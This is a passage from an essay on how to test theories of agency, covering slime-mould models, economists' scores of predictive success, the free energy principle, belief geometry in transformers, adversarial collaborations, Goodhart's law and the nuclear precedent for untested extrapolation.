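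Suppose two food sources are connected by a short route with one segment between them and a long route with three. Set α and β to 1, and let the set point be 1 at the food and 0 everywhere else. The density settles at 0.525 at each food source, 0.35 on the short route and 0.15 at the thinnest point of the long one, so the long route never disappears. We could make it disappear by lowering its set points below zero, but a negative density makes no physical sense, and we would have to know the solution to the maze already. So the equation doesn't predict the slime mould's famous ability to settle on the shortest route. Control theory can predict it with a different model. In a 2007 model by Atsushi Tero and colleagues, tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the others wither, until the shortest route remains.

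The control theorist and the cognitive scientist both predict that the slime mould won't learn, though only one of them calls it an agent. Here they disagree only about the word. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. The slime moulds were slow at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as others did on a plain bridge. After two days without the substance, they were slow again. This is a simple form of learning, so it is evidence against both predictions, though it doesn't show that a slime mould could transfer what it learned in one maze to another.

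The biologist's prediction is too vague to test until someone specifies a disturbance and what would count as adapting to it. Under its formula, the whole system's goal depends on its parts' goals and how they coordinate, which would be true of almost any behaviour. The computer scientist's prediction is the most precise. It implies that a network with 200 nodes takes about 4.6 times as long as one with 100. But Hallgren doesn't derive the formula or compare it with measurements.

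He writes that empirical tests have shown that different predictions hold in different contexts, but he describes no such test and cites no study of slime moulds. The example is a good list of experiments to run, but it isn't yet evidence that each field's description succeeds at its own task.

### Whether one structure lies behind the models

Even if several descriptions of a slime mould are useful, something about the slime mould must make them useful. A commenter on *A taxonomy of agents* asked why the concept of an agent compresses some things and not others. Another, in a discussion of *Grokking the intentional stance*, asked what about a system's workings lets us model it as an agent and still predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A mature theory might answer both questions by finding one structure behind all the fields' models.

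*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a structure. It describes a goal as a position in a space of possible states, and competence as the ability to reach that position from many starting points by reducing the distance to it. The space might be a room, the possible shapes of a body, or the possible patterns of gene activity. A learning system also "remaps" the space, which means it updates its representation of the space as it gains experience.

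One of their examples is a flatworm whose head degenerates when experimenters expose it to barium. It then grows a new head that tolerates barium, although flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild. A disagreement about embryos also gives the proposal some support. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* thought embryos weren't much like agents, because they are fairly easy to disrupt and don't get back on course. But Hartl and colleagues cite tadpoles with scrambled faces that still develop into frogs with normal faces.

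This structure may fit too many systems. A marble in a bowl, for example, also reaches the bottom from any starting point. Hartl and colleagues require the system to reduce the distance "actively", so they need to say what that excludes. Remapping would exclude the marble, but they apply the term to stem cells, antibodies, brains and language models. It isn't clear what else we could infer about a system from knowing that it remaps.

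Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that a system's degree of agency depends instead on how many nested structures it contains and how deep the nesting goes. If a company's departments count as such structures, a firm with ten layers of management could have a high degree of agency even if it never managed to change course. Hartl and colleagues would presumably call that firm incompetent. Researchers could therefore test whether nesting and competence are correlated.

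The view that no single structure exists also has a weakness, because a sufficiently flexible description can fit any observation. *A phylogeny of agents*, another post about how fields came to model agents differently, suggests that an economist might see an ant colony's chemical trails as price signals. One commenter objected that nobody in the colony pays anyone, and that such descriptions may suggest good questions but are neither true nor false. The author replied that economists' mathematics does predict how foragers coordinate. When a patch of food begins to run out, the trail should get stronger if its strength is like the price of food, because scarce goods cost more, but weaker if it is like a wage for foragers. Trails do fade when ants stop finding food, but an economist who picked "wage" only after seeing this would not have predicted anything.

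Hallgren compares the choice between fields to a physicist's choice between thermodynamics and kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. But this comparison supports his opponents better, because physicists can derive the thermodynamic behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Both descriptions work because of one underlying structure. Hallgren himself hopes for a "compositional theory" that builds complex abilities out of simple ones. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* suggests that biology and AI research both inherited their models of agents from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, but notes that this is unverified.

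The best evidence for one structure would be a translation between fields that works on new systems. For example, a researcher could block an ant colony's trail, measure how quickly the colony recovers, and use that measurement in a control theorist's model to predict how the colony will divide its foragers between two patches of food, which is the economist's question. She could then apply the same calculation, unchanged, to a slime mould dividing itself between two foods. If it worked, it would be hard to believe that the two fields had merely chosen convenient descriptions. If every new system needed its own translation, Hallgren's view would be more plausible, but this would be weaker evidence because someone might still find a translation that works for all of them.

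### A set of borderline cases

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about how to classify thermostats, so checking whether a theory classifies them correctly is a weak test. It is better to ask what follows from the classification.

| Case | What the theory has to decide | Something to predict from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whether following one fixed rule is enough | Whether anything short of resetting or rewiring it changes its responses |
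| Bacterium | Whether the agent is the cell or its lineage | Whether a cell ever stops following a chemical that no longer leads to food |
| Slime mould | Whether an agent needs a nervous system | Whether it solves its second maze faster than its first |
| Ant colony | Whether the ants, the colony or both are agents | Whether the colony's choices change when half its ants are replaced |
| Firm | Whether a group of people with conflicting aims has its own goals | Whether its priorities survive a complete change of managers |
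| Language model with tools | Whether the agent includes the tools and instructions | Whether it finds another way to finish a task when a tool fails |

The theory's supporters should first write down their rules for sorting systems. Two other people should then apply the rules separately, since a classification is of little use if only its inventor can apply it. Before anyone runs the experiments, the supporters should record what each classification implies about the last column. Hartl and colleagues' idea of a "spectrum of persuadability" could supply more such predictions. They treat claims about cognition as hypotheses about what will change a system's behaviour, such as rewiring it, resetting its goals, training it with rewards or giving it reasons.

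Everyone in the field knows these six cases, so a theorist may have designed the rules to fit them. The judge should hold back other cases until the rules are fixed. The immune system would be a good choice because one commenter on the taxonomy project recommended immunology for testing classifications of agents. If the theorist adds an exception for the immune system, the judge needs new cases to test the revised rules.

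Suppose a theory has a class of systems that try many options at once and strengthen whichever ones succeed. Ant colonies belong to it, because ants explore in many directions and reinforce the trails that lead to food. Some colonies with a strong trail to a poor source of food may keep using it after a better source appears, a weakness that isn't part of the class's definition. The immune system also belongs to the class, because it makes a huge variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader. So we might expect it to get stuck on early successes too, and it often does. People who catch a new strain of flu tend to produce antibodies suited to a strain they met earlier in life.

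Because both facts were known in advance, this only illustrates the method. A real test would use a system whose behaviour nobody has checked. The slime mould belongs to the same class, so a researcher could give it poor food first and put better food nearby a day later. She would also need to test systems outside the class for comparison. If those got stuck just as often, knowing the class wouldn't have helped her predict the result.

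## Scoring the theory's predictions

Suppose a theory of agency correctly predicts 95 per cent of what a slime mould does. That figure alone doesn't show that the theory is good. Its supporters may have worded it so loosely that it would fit almost any behaviour. A much simpler rule, such as "it will keep growing in the same direction", might be right 96 per cent of the time. Unless we know how much of the behaviour is chance, we also can't tell whether the 5 per cent the theory gets wrong counts against it.

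Economists have tested a formal theory of choice for longer than anyone else, and they have worked out scores that deal with these problems.

### Hits minus area

Some theories pick out a set of possible outcomes and predict that the real one will be among them. *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (Selten, 1989) analyses a score for such theories that the economist Reinhard Selten and a colleague introduced in 1983. The score is the hit rate minus the area. The hit rate is the share of predictions that come true, and the area is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows.

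Suppose a slime mould is placed in the middle of a dish divided into ten equal sectors, and a theory predicts which sectors it might grow into. The theory's score is the fraction of the time it is right minus the fraction of sectors it allows. A theory that allows nine sectors and is right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. One that allows only two sectors and is right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A theory that allows all ten sectors scores 0, and picking sectors at random also scores 0 on average.

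Dividing the hit rate by the area instead favours theories that are very precise but nearly always wrong. A theory that allows only one outcome in a thousand and is right 1 per cent of the time would score 10, while the theory with two sectors would score only 3.5. Selten proved that a set of plausible requirements for such a score leads to the hit rate minus the area.

Selten's score matters most when a theory passes its tests easily. Economists often check whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function. If she gets richer every year while prices stay the same, and always spends her whole budget, she passes whatever she buys, because she could never have afforded this year's purchases last year. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, asked whether passing supports the theory or only shows that almost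 any purchases would pass. They applied Selten's score to consumer data and found that it can radically change one's view of how well the theory does.

### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

Many theories predict a number, and for these the size of the error matters more than the count of correct predictions. What counts as good accuracy depends on the subject. Predicting with 55 per cent accuracy whether a share price will rise or fall would be a remarkable achievement, but the same accuracy would be hopeless for predicting the Earth's movements.

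Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a theory's error with two others, the error of a naive rule and the smallest error anyone could achieve with the same information. The completeness score is

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

Suppose the naive rule has an error of 100, the theory has an error of 40, and the best possible prediction has an error of 20. The theory reduces the error by 60 of a possible 80 points, so its score is 75 per cent.

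They estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each situation in the data, the average of what people did. They fill in the table with some of the data and test it on the rest. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, applies this method to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give some probabilities too much weight and others too little.

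| | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's error is large, but the lookup table's is almost as large. Students disagree about what a lottery is worth, and no rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict each student's answer.

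The score can also show when a comparison of error rates is misleading. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model in which some people playing an unfamiliar game choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others think further ahead. The model was almost equally complete for two sets of games, at 68 and 67 per cent, although it predicted the wrong move 49 per cent of the time in the first set and 44 per cent in the second. Moves in the second set were more predictable, with a best achievable error rate of 34 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the first. The model was 97 per cent complete for games where one move was by far the best reply to random play. The best model they tried of how people make up sequences of coin tosses was only 24 per cent complete.

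A theory can score high and still leave much to discover. The lookup table uses only what the researchers measured, so if they also recorded how long each student took to answer, the best achievable error might fall, which would lower prospect theory's score. The score also depends on the situations in the data, and all 50 lotteries had just two possible outcomes.

The choice of naive rule can matter even more. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) analyses the half of the Zurich lotteries that involve gains and uses a cruder rule, the midpoint between the two prizes. Expected utility scores 62 per cent against that rule. The paper's error figures imply that the same predictions on the same data would score only about 24 per cent against the average payout. Anyone who reports a completeness score for a theory of agency should therefore report it against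 the best simple rule that critics can think of.

The lookup table is also hard to build for many agents. Most chess positions after the opening occur only once, so nobody can use this method to measure how close Maia, the network that predicts human moves, comes to the best achievable accuracy. The table is easier to build for language models, because researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times and record how often it gives each answer.

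### Fitting invented data

Selten's score doesn't work well for theories expressed as formulas. A theory that predicts exact numbers allows a vanishingly small share of the possible outcomes, so its area is zero however flexible the formula is. Areas can also mislead when they aren't zero. Suppose we measure two quantities between 0 and 1. One theory allows any result in which the second quantity is larger than the first. Another divides the possible results into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Both theories have an area of one half, but the chessboard theory barely constrains the result, because every possible result is very close to a black square.

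Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure restrictiveness differently in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (journal version 2026). They generate random data sets that obey a few basic constraints, such as people valuing a lottery more when its prizes improve. They fit the theory to each set as closely as possible, find its average error, and divide by the average error of a naive rule. Restrictiveness is 0 for a theory that fits all the random data sets perfectly and 1 for a theory that does no better than the naive rule. In the example with two quantities, the first theory gets about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

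| | Adjustable parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lotteries* | | | |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| *Games* | | | |
| Levels of thinking | 1 | 0.992 | 44% |
| Best reply to random play, with mistakes | 1 | 0.970 | 73% |
| Levels of thinking, with mistakes | 2 | 0.971 | 73% |

Disappointment aversion means that people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's value to them. The levels-of-thinking model scores lower than its earlier 67 or 68 per cent, partly because it now has to predict how often people choose each move, not just which move is most popular.

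Prospect theory's score of 95 per cent is less impressive because the theory is not very restrictive. It would have fitted most data fairly well, provided people preferred better lotteries to worse ones. The models of games fit the real data much less closely, but they would have fitted almost none of the invented data, so their success is better evidence that they capture a real pattern. Counting parameters would not have revealed how restrictive the models are, since the last two models of games are equally restrictive although one has twice as many parameters.

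A theory's restrictiveness also depends on the test. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 for a set of six-outcome lotteries. Researchers can therefore calculate in advance which tests would be hard for a theory to pass, and then run those.

A simple rule may beat a theory on both restrictiveness and completeness. Fudenberg and colleagues looked at 43 Indian villages where a lender had told a few people about a new loan scheme. In predicting how many households took out loans, a model of how the news spread from person to person had a restrictiveness of 0.933 and a completeness of 7 per cent. A linear formula based only on how well connected the people first told were scored 0.976 and 26 per cent. The completeness figures are imprecise with so few villages, but the result is a reason not to trust a theory just because it describes a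 plausible mechanism.

In a 2020 draft of the same paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compare restrictiveness to falsifiability. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it, and restrictiveness turns this yes-or-no test into a matter of degree. Rohin Shah's method constructs a utility function that perfectly fits any behaviour, so its completeness is 100 per cent and its restrictiveness is 0.

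The researchers still have to decide which invented data to include. This choice made little difference for prospect theory. Its restrictiveness stayed between 0.27 and 0.32 under modest changes to how they drew the data, and was 0.29 when they dropped the requirement that people prefer better lotteries. The choice might matter more for a theory of agency, because there is no agreed list of the behaviours an arbitrary system could show.

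### Scoring a theory before fitting it

Both scores use the version of the theory that best fits the data, so they include any accuracy gained by fitting. Einsiedler points out that people who hold a theory usually also have views about its parameters. Believers in prospect theory, for example, expect people to exaggerate small probabilities by roughly a certain amount. She therefore draws parameters at random from the range that earlier studies support, without fitting anything to the new data, and averages the results.

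| | Completeness after fitting | Completeness with parameters from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% |

Disappointment aversion looks slightly better than expected utility when fitted to the data, but it is almost worthless as a forecast. Prospect theory loses a third of its score when used to forecast, but remains the best of the three. If its parameters can take any value the formula normally permits, it does considerably worse than guessing the midpoint. The test isn't fully independent, because the review that supplied prospect theory's parameters includes the Zurich study, but that study was only one of the 166 papers reviewed.

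People often want a theory of agency so that they can predict what a system will do before they have seen it do anything similar. A theorist who claims that a new AI system maximises some utility function has predicted nothing until she specifies the function, or at least says which functions are likely.

Einsiedler also asks theorists to declare in advance which situations their theory covers. A broad theory then gains credit for each kind of situation where it predicts well and loses credit for each kind where it does worse than the naive rule. If someone claims that a theory applies to bacteria, companies and language models, poor predictions about companies should lower its score.

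### Novel predictions

Scores like these give every correct prediction equal weight, but some are much better evidence than others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that when a prediction fails, scientists usually change one of the surrounding assumptions rather than abandon the theory's central claims. He considered this reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true.

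The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice kept Newton's theory when a planet strayed from its predicted path, and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The first time, the planet was Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

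Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it, so his result wasn't a prediction in the ordinary sense. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, argued that it should still count as novel because Einstein hadn't built his theory to fit it. This seems right. Credit should depend on whether the theorist could have adjusted the theory to get the answer, which is easiest to check when nobody knew the fact yet. Kahneman and Tversky, for instance, developed prospect theory partly to account for choices like the ones Allais described, so it deserves little credit for fitting them.

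Someone judging a theory of agency should ask for a list of facts that played no part in building it, and ask what rival theories predicted. A prediction that every theory makes, such as that a hungry mouse will go towards cheese, doesn't help her choose between them.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is one of the most ambitious attempts at a general theory of agents. Roughly, it holds that anything which stays distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. For an observation o, this is

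F = −log₂ p(o) + D.

The first term is the surprise of the observation, which is larger for less probable observations. D measures how far the system's beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give, and is 0 if they match.

Suppose a woman wakes up and sees that the pavement is wet. She had thought there was a 50 per cent chance of rain overnight. The pavement is wet 90 per cent of the time after rain and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, so the probability of a wet pavement was 50 per cent and the surprise is 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 90 per cent sure that it rained. If she is, her free energy is 1 bit. If she still thinks rain was 50 per cent likely, D is about 0.74 and her free energy is about 1.74 bits.

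An agent can reduce free energy by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it is surprised less often. Friston uses the second option to bring goals into the theory. An animal that needs to be warm "expects" to be warm, and it moves into the sun because being cold would be surprising. Treating goals as a kind of belief makes the theory elegant, but it blurs the distinction between goals and beliefs, which many people want a theory of agency to explain.

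It also makes the theory very hard to refute. If a moth flies into a flame, a modeller can suppose that it expected to be near bright lights. Since she can choose the expectations after seeing the behaviour, she can always find some that fit, just as Shah could always find a utility function. Friston accepted this in a 2018 interview, saying that nobody could falsify the principle and comparing it to the principle of stationary action in physics. The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that it is best understood as mathematics for building models, and that nothing about the world follows from the mathematics alone.

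Supporters reply that particular models built with the principle are testable. For example, a model of a rat's brain that specifies its expectations and how it updates them can turn out to be wrong. This is a fair reply, since data can't refute probability theory either and nobody complains about that. But when such a model predicts correctly, the result should count as evidence for the model's specific assumptions rather than for the principle, just as an accurate weather forecast supports the meteorologists' assumptions rather than probability theory.

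An experiment by Takuya Isomura, Kiyoshi Kotani, Yasuhiko Jimbo and Friston (2023) shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. They grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them through electrodes. Each electrode's activity depended on a mixture of two hidden signals, so the neurons had to separate the signals to represent them. Over time, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other.

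Isomura and colleagues used the neurons' activity to infer a model of what the network "believed" about the hidden signals. From early recordings, they accurately predicted how the connections between neurons would change later. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the signals, as the model would predict if the drugs had altered the network's prior beliefs.

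These are predictions about later data, and they could have failed. However, the method relies on a proof that an ordinary model of a neural network, with a familiar kind of learning rule, is mathematically equivalent to one that minimises free energy. A neuroscientist could use the ordinary model to make the same predictions without knowing about the free energy principle. The experiment therefore supports the model without favouring either description. If the predictions had failed, the researchers could have kept the principle and tried a different model. The neurons' activity also had no effect on the signals they received, so the experiment tested something like belief but not goals or action.

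### Belief states inside transformers

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) made a prediction that is easier to credit to the theory behind it. They applied computational mechanics to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics and mathematics that studies what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible.

The researchers trained a small transformer on strings of symbols from a simple machine with three hidden states. At each step, the machine produces a symbol and may change its state. An ideal observer who knows how the machine works can't see which state it is in, but can give each state a probability. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after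 each symbol, which moves the point. For this machine, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate without looking at any network.

They then searched for a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle. The mapped activity reproduced the fractal, but only after training. They had trained the network only to predict the next symbol, without showing it the hidden states or rewarding it for representing them.

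A second machine tested the theory's less intuitive prediction that a network will keep information it needs later, even when that information doesn't help predict the next symbol. The machine produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. A network that only had to predict the next symbol could therefore discard the first bit after seeing it, but an ideal predictor has to keep it to predict the third. The transformer's activity did preserve such distinctions, though the researchers had to combine several of its layers to recover all of them.

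This prediction does well by Lakatos's standard. The fractal is a very specific shape that the theory predicted in advance, and someone who thought that transformers merely memorise common phrases would have had no reason to expect it. However, the theory shows only that a perfect predictor must carry this information in some form. It doesn't imply that a linear map could recover the information, so that part of the result was an additional discovery.

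Later work made the predictions more detailed. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues noted that a transformer's attention mechanism processes earlier symbols in parallel, while Bayes' rule is normally applied to one symbol at a time. They adjusted the equations for this and predicted the different shapes that appear partway through the network and much of how attention produces them. Paul Riechers and colleagues studied sequences that a small machine following the mathematics of quantum theory can produce, but that no ordinary machine with finitely many hidden states can. Networks trained on these sequences represented the beliefs appropriate to the small machine.

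Shai and colleagues (2026) studied worlds made of several independent parts. A network could represent every combination of the parts, which takes an enormous amount of space as the number of parts grows, or it could represent each part separately. The theory predicts a different geometry for each. Transformers represented the parts separately, and early in training they tended to do so even when the parts weren't quite independent and separating them made the predictions worse.

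This work covers only part of agency. It bears on what Wentworth wanted to know about world models, and it gives researchers a precise account of what a belief inside a network might look like. But the networks predict sequences they can't influence, and the theory doesn't identify any goals in them or which parts of a system are agents. The researchers also knew exactly which machine had produced the data. Nobody knows the hidden machine behind English text, so nobody can draw the corresponding picture for a large language model and check whether the model contains it.

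### Contests between rival theories

Supporters of a theory usually design their own tests and tend to choose ones it will pass. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium's adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a good model for testing theories of agency.

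In global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories had published plenty of favourable evidence but had rarely tested the theories against each other.

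The rivals and a group of neutral researchers registered the design, the conflicting predictions and their interpretation before collecting the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral laboratories recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in epilepsy patients who already had them, electrodes inside the skull.

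| | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | The back of the brain is enough | The front reveals it too | The front revealed the type of picture but not reliably which way it faced |
| How long the response lasts | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Some areas at the back responded throughout; the second burst was mostly missing |
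| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and visual areas, briefly | Some synchrony between front and visual areas; no lasting synchrony at the back |

Neither theory won, because each made a prediction that failed. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory because, on that theory, consciousness consists of connections within the network. The missing second burst is a problem for the workspace theory because what a person is conscious of changes when a blank screen replaces the picture.

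Both sides can still explain the results that went against them. A workspace theorist can suggest that participants barely noticed the pictures vanishing, since nothing in their task depended on it. A defender of integrated information theory can point out that the electrodes, which surgeons had implanted for medical reasons, covered only part of the relevant area. These may be good objections, but they would be more convincing if the theorists had raised them before seeing the results.

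Scientists also had a more basic dispute about what the experiment had tested. After the researchers announced early results in 2023, more than a hundred scientists signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the predictions in the contest didn't follow from the theory's core ideas. The theory's central quantity is far too hard to calculate for a human brain, and its supporters had used additional assumptions to get from the mathematics to a prediction about the back of the brain. Other researchers thought the word "pseudoscience" was unjustified, but the complaint about the predictions is serious. If it is correct, a failed prediction is only weak evidence against the theory, just as a successful one would have been only weak evidence for it.

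The same complaint applies to theories of agency, because most of them are also a long way from any measurement. Suppose two theorists disagree about slime moulds. One uses Tero and colleagues' model of thickening tubes, and the other treats the slime mould as an agent that learns. They could agree on a pair of mazes and each register a prediction of how long the slime mould will take to solve the second after practising on the first. Before the experiment, each should write out the steps from the theory to the prediction and mark which steps are extra assumptions. Each should also state which claim they would give up if the prediction failed. If a theorist would give up only an extra assumption, the experiment can't test that theorist's theory. A neutral laboratory could then run the experiment and calculate how well each model would have fitted invented times.

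## Trusting the theory for agents that cannot be tested first

People most need a theory of agency for machines far more capable than any they have observed, and they can't safely test it on those machines first. Altair thinks powerful agents would be "fatally dangerous by default", so building one just to check a theory wouldn't be worth it. Even people who think the danger is much smaller have to rely on a theory beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

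### Goodhart's law

Optimisation makes this harder because it tends to find the cases where a theory is wrong. *Why Agent Foundations?* repeats a story about a Soviet nail factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made and, within a few years, was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When planners rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

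A measure taken from a theory of agency could fail in the same way. Suppose a theory gives every AI design a safety score, and developers build the highest-scoring of 10,000 designs. Even if nobody cheats, the developers are more likely to pick a design that the theory overrates.

If designers choose the design with the highest score, and no score is off by more than e, the true value of their choice is at most 2e below that of the best design. If the best design has true value V, it scores at least V − e, so the chosen design must also score at least V − e. The chosen design's true value is at most e below its score, so it is at least V − 2e. This holds however many designs they compare.

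Suppose the theory's scores for 10,000 designs are off by 0.01 on average. The errors then total 100, and a single design could account for all of that. If true values range from 0 to 10 and the theory overrates one worthless design by 100, that design will get the highest score and the developers will build it. If they had first checked the theory on 100 designs chosen at random, they would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding no error.

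Wentworth concludes that the problem is poor generalisation rather than approximation itself. An approximate measure is fine if it stays approximately right everywhere, but optimisation pushes things into new situations where it may no longer be. A completeness score can miss this problem because it is based on average error. A theory might capture 95 per cent of the predictable variation across a thousand systems and still be badly wrong about the one that somebody builds.

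Most real measures probably fall between these two examples, and the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. For instance, if the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 20 points above average has an expected true value 10 points above average. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, higher scores go with lower true values among the highest-scoring options.

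*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) applies a similar distinction to reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. A common safeguard is to penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this doesn't solve the problem if very large errors in the scores are common enough. The paper reports the scores of random strings of text and the results of a search for strings with extremely high scores. Both were consistent with the milder kind of error, but the tests covered only small and medium-sized models.

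One reply to Wentworth was that engineers never have a perfect measure and work to a tolerance instead. That is reasonable, but a tolerance is only useful if somebody knows how large the errors can get. Another reply was that the aim is to build machines that share our goals, and such machines wouldn't look for every flaw in a definition. That is also reasonable, but the developers with 10,000 designs went wrong even though no machine was hostile.

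### What justifies extrapolation

People often extrapolate from a trend without knowing what causes it. One such trend is in AI models' 50 per cent time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes about half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that the horizon for such models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of between 15 and 40 minutes.

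Knowing the mechanism makes it easier to trust a theory for agents that can't be tested first, especially if the theory also specifies where it stops applying. People considered the one-time pad, an encryption method, secure before anyone could prove it. Claude Shannon's proof in the 1940s made the conditions for its security explicit. The key must be random, secret, at least as long as the message and never used twice. Soviet intelligence reused some of its keys in that decade, and American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. Anyone who knew the conditions could have predicted the danger in advance. A theory of agency should also list its conditions, so that engineers can check whether a new machine meets them.

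Another good sign is that a new theory recovers older, successful theories as special cases. According to Einstein, an object's momentum is Newton's value divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. For a satellite, the two values differ by less than one part in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light they differ by half a per cent, and at nine-tenths Einstein's value is 2.3 times Newton's. Einstein's theory therefore explains why Newton's worked so well, and it lets us calculate where Newton's fails, which we couldn't do from Newton's theory alone.

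A commenter on *We are confused about agency* proposed a similar test for theories of bounded agents and argued that this kind of correspondence isn't unique to physics. But passing the test doesn't show that a theory is right. Infinitely many formulas match Newton's at low speeds and disagree with one another at high speeds.

Theories of agency may have one advantage here. A powerful machine would lie somewhere between the limited agents we can observe and the unlimited ones that theorists have described. If a theory were right about both, predicting the machine's behaviour would be more like interpolation than extrapolation. However, the behaviour of AIXI, one of these unlimited agents, depends on its reference machine, so the theory's account of unlimited agents is not very secure. Agents between the two extremes might also behave in unexpected ways.

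Wyeth points out that a theory covering one safe design would be enough to build it, so nobody needs a theory of every powerful agent. Designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking an arbitrary design. For example, programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, although no method can check every possible program. But he warns that agents designed from theory tend to become hard to understand as they run.

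### The nuclear precedent

Altair is encouraged by nuclear physics, where he says researchers got the first reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". The first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group achieved in Chicago in December 1942, supports his point well.

In a pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is less than 1, a single neutron from outside produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. Fermi's group had already built about thirty smaller piles that couldn't reach this point. As the final pile grew, they measured the neutrons after adding layers and plotted roughly the inverse of the count, which falls to zero as k approaches 1. So while the pile was still safely below the threshold,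 they could predict which layer would take it past.

The first bombs also worked, but the physicists relied heavily on experiments and were less sure of the details. In 1944, measurements by Emilio Segrè's group showed that plutonium from a reactor gave off far more stray neutrons than the earlier samples, so the Los Alamos laboratory had to abandon one of its two main designs. The first test explosion, in July 1945, yielded about 21 kilotons by the estimates of the time. Scientists at the site had bet on yields ranging from zero to 45 kilotons. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later had never had a full test.

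Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times the 6 or so its designers expected. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died some months later.

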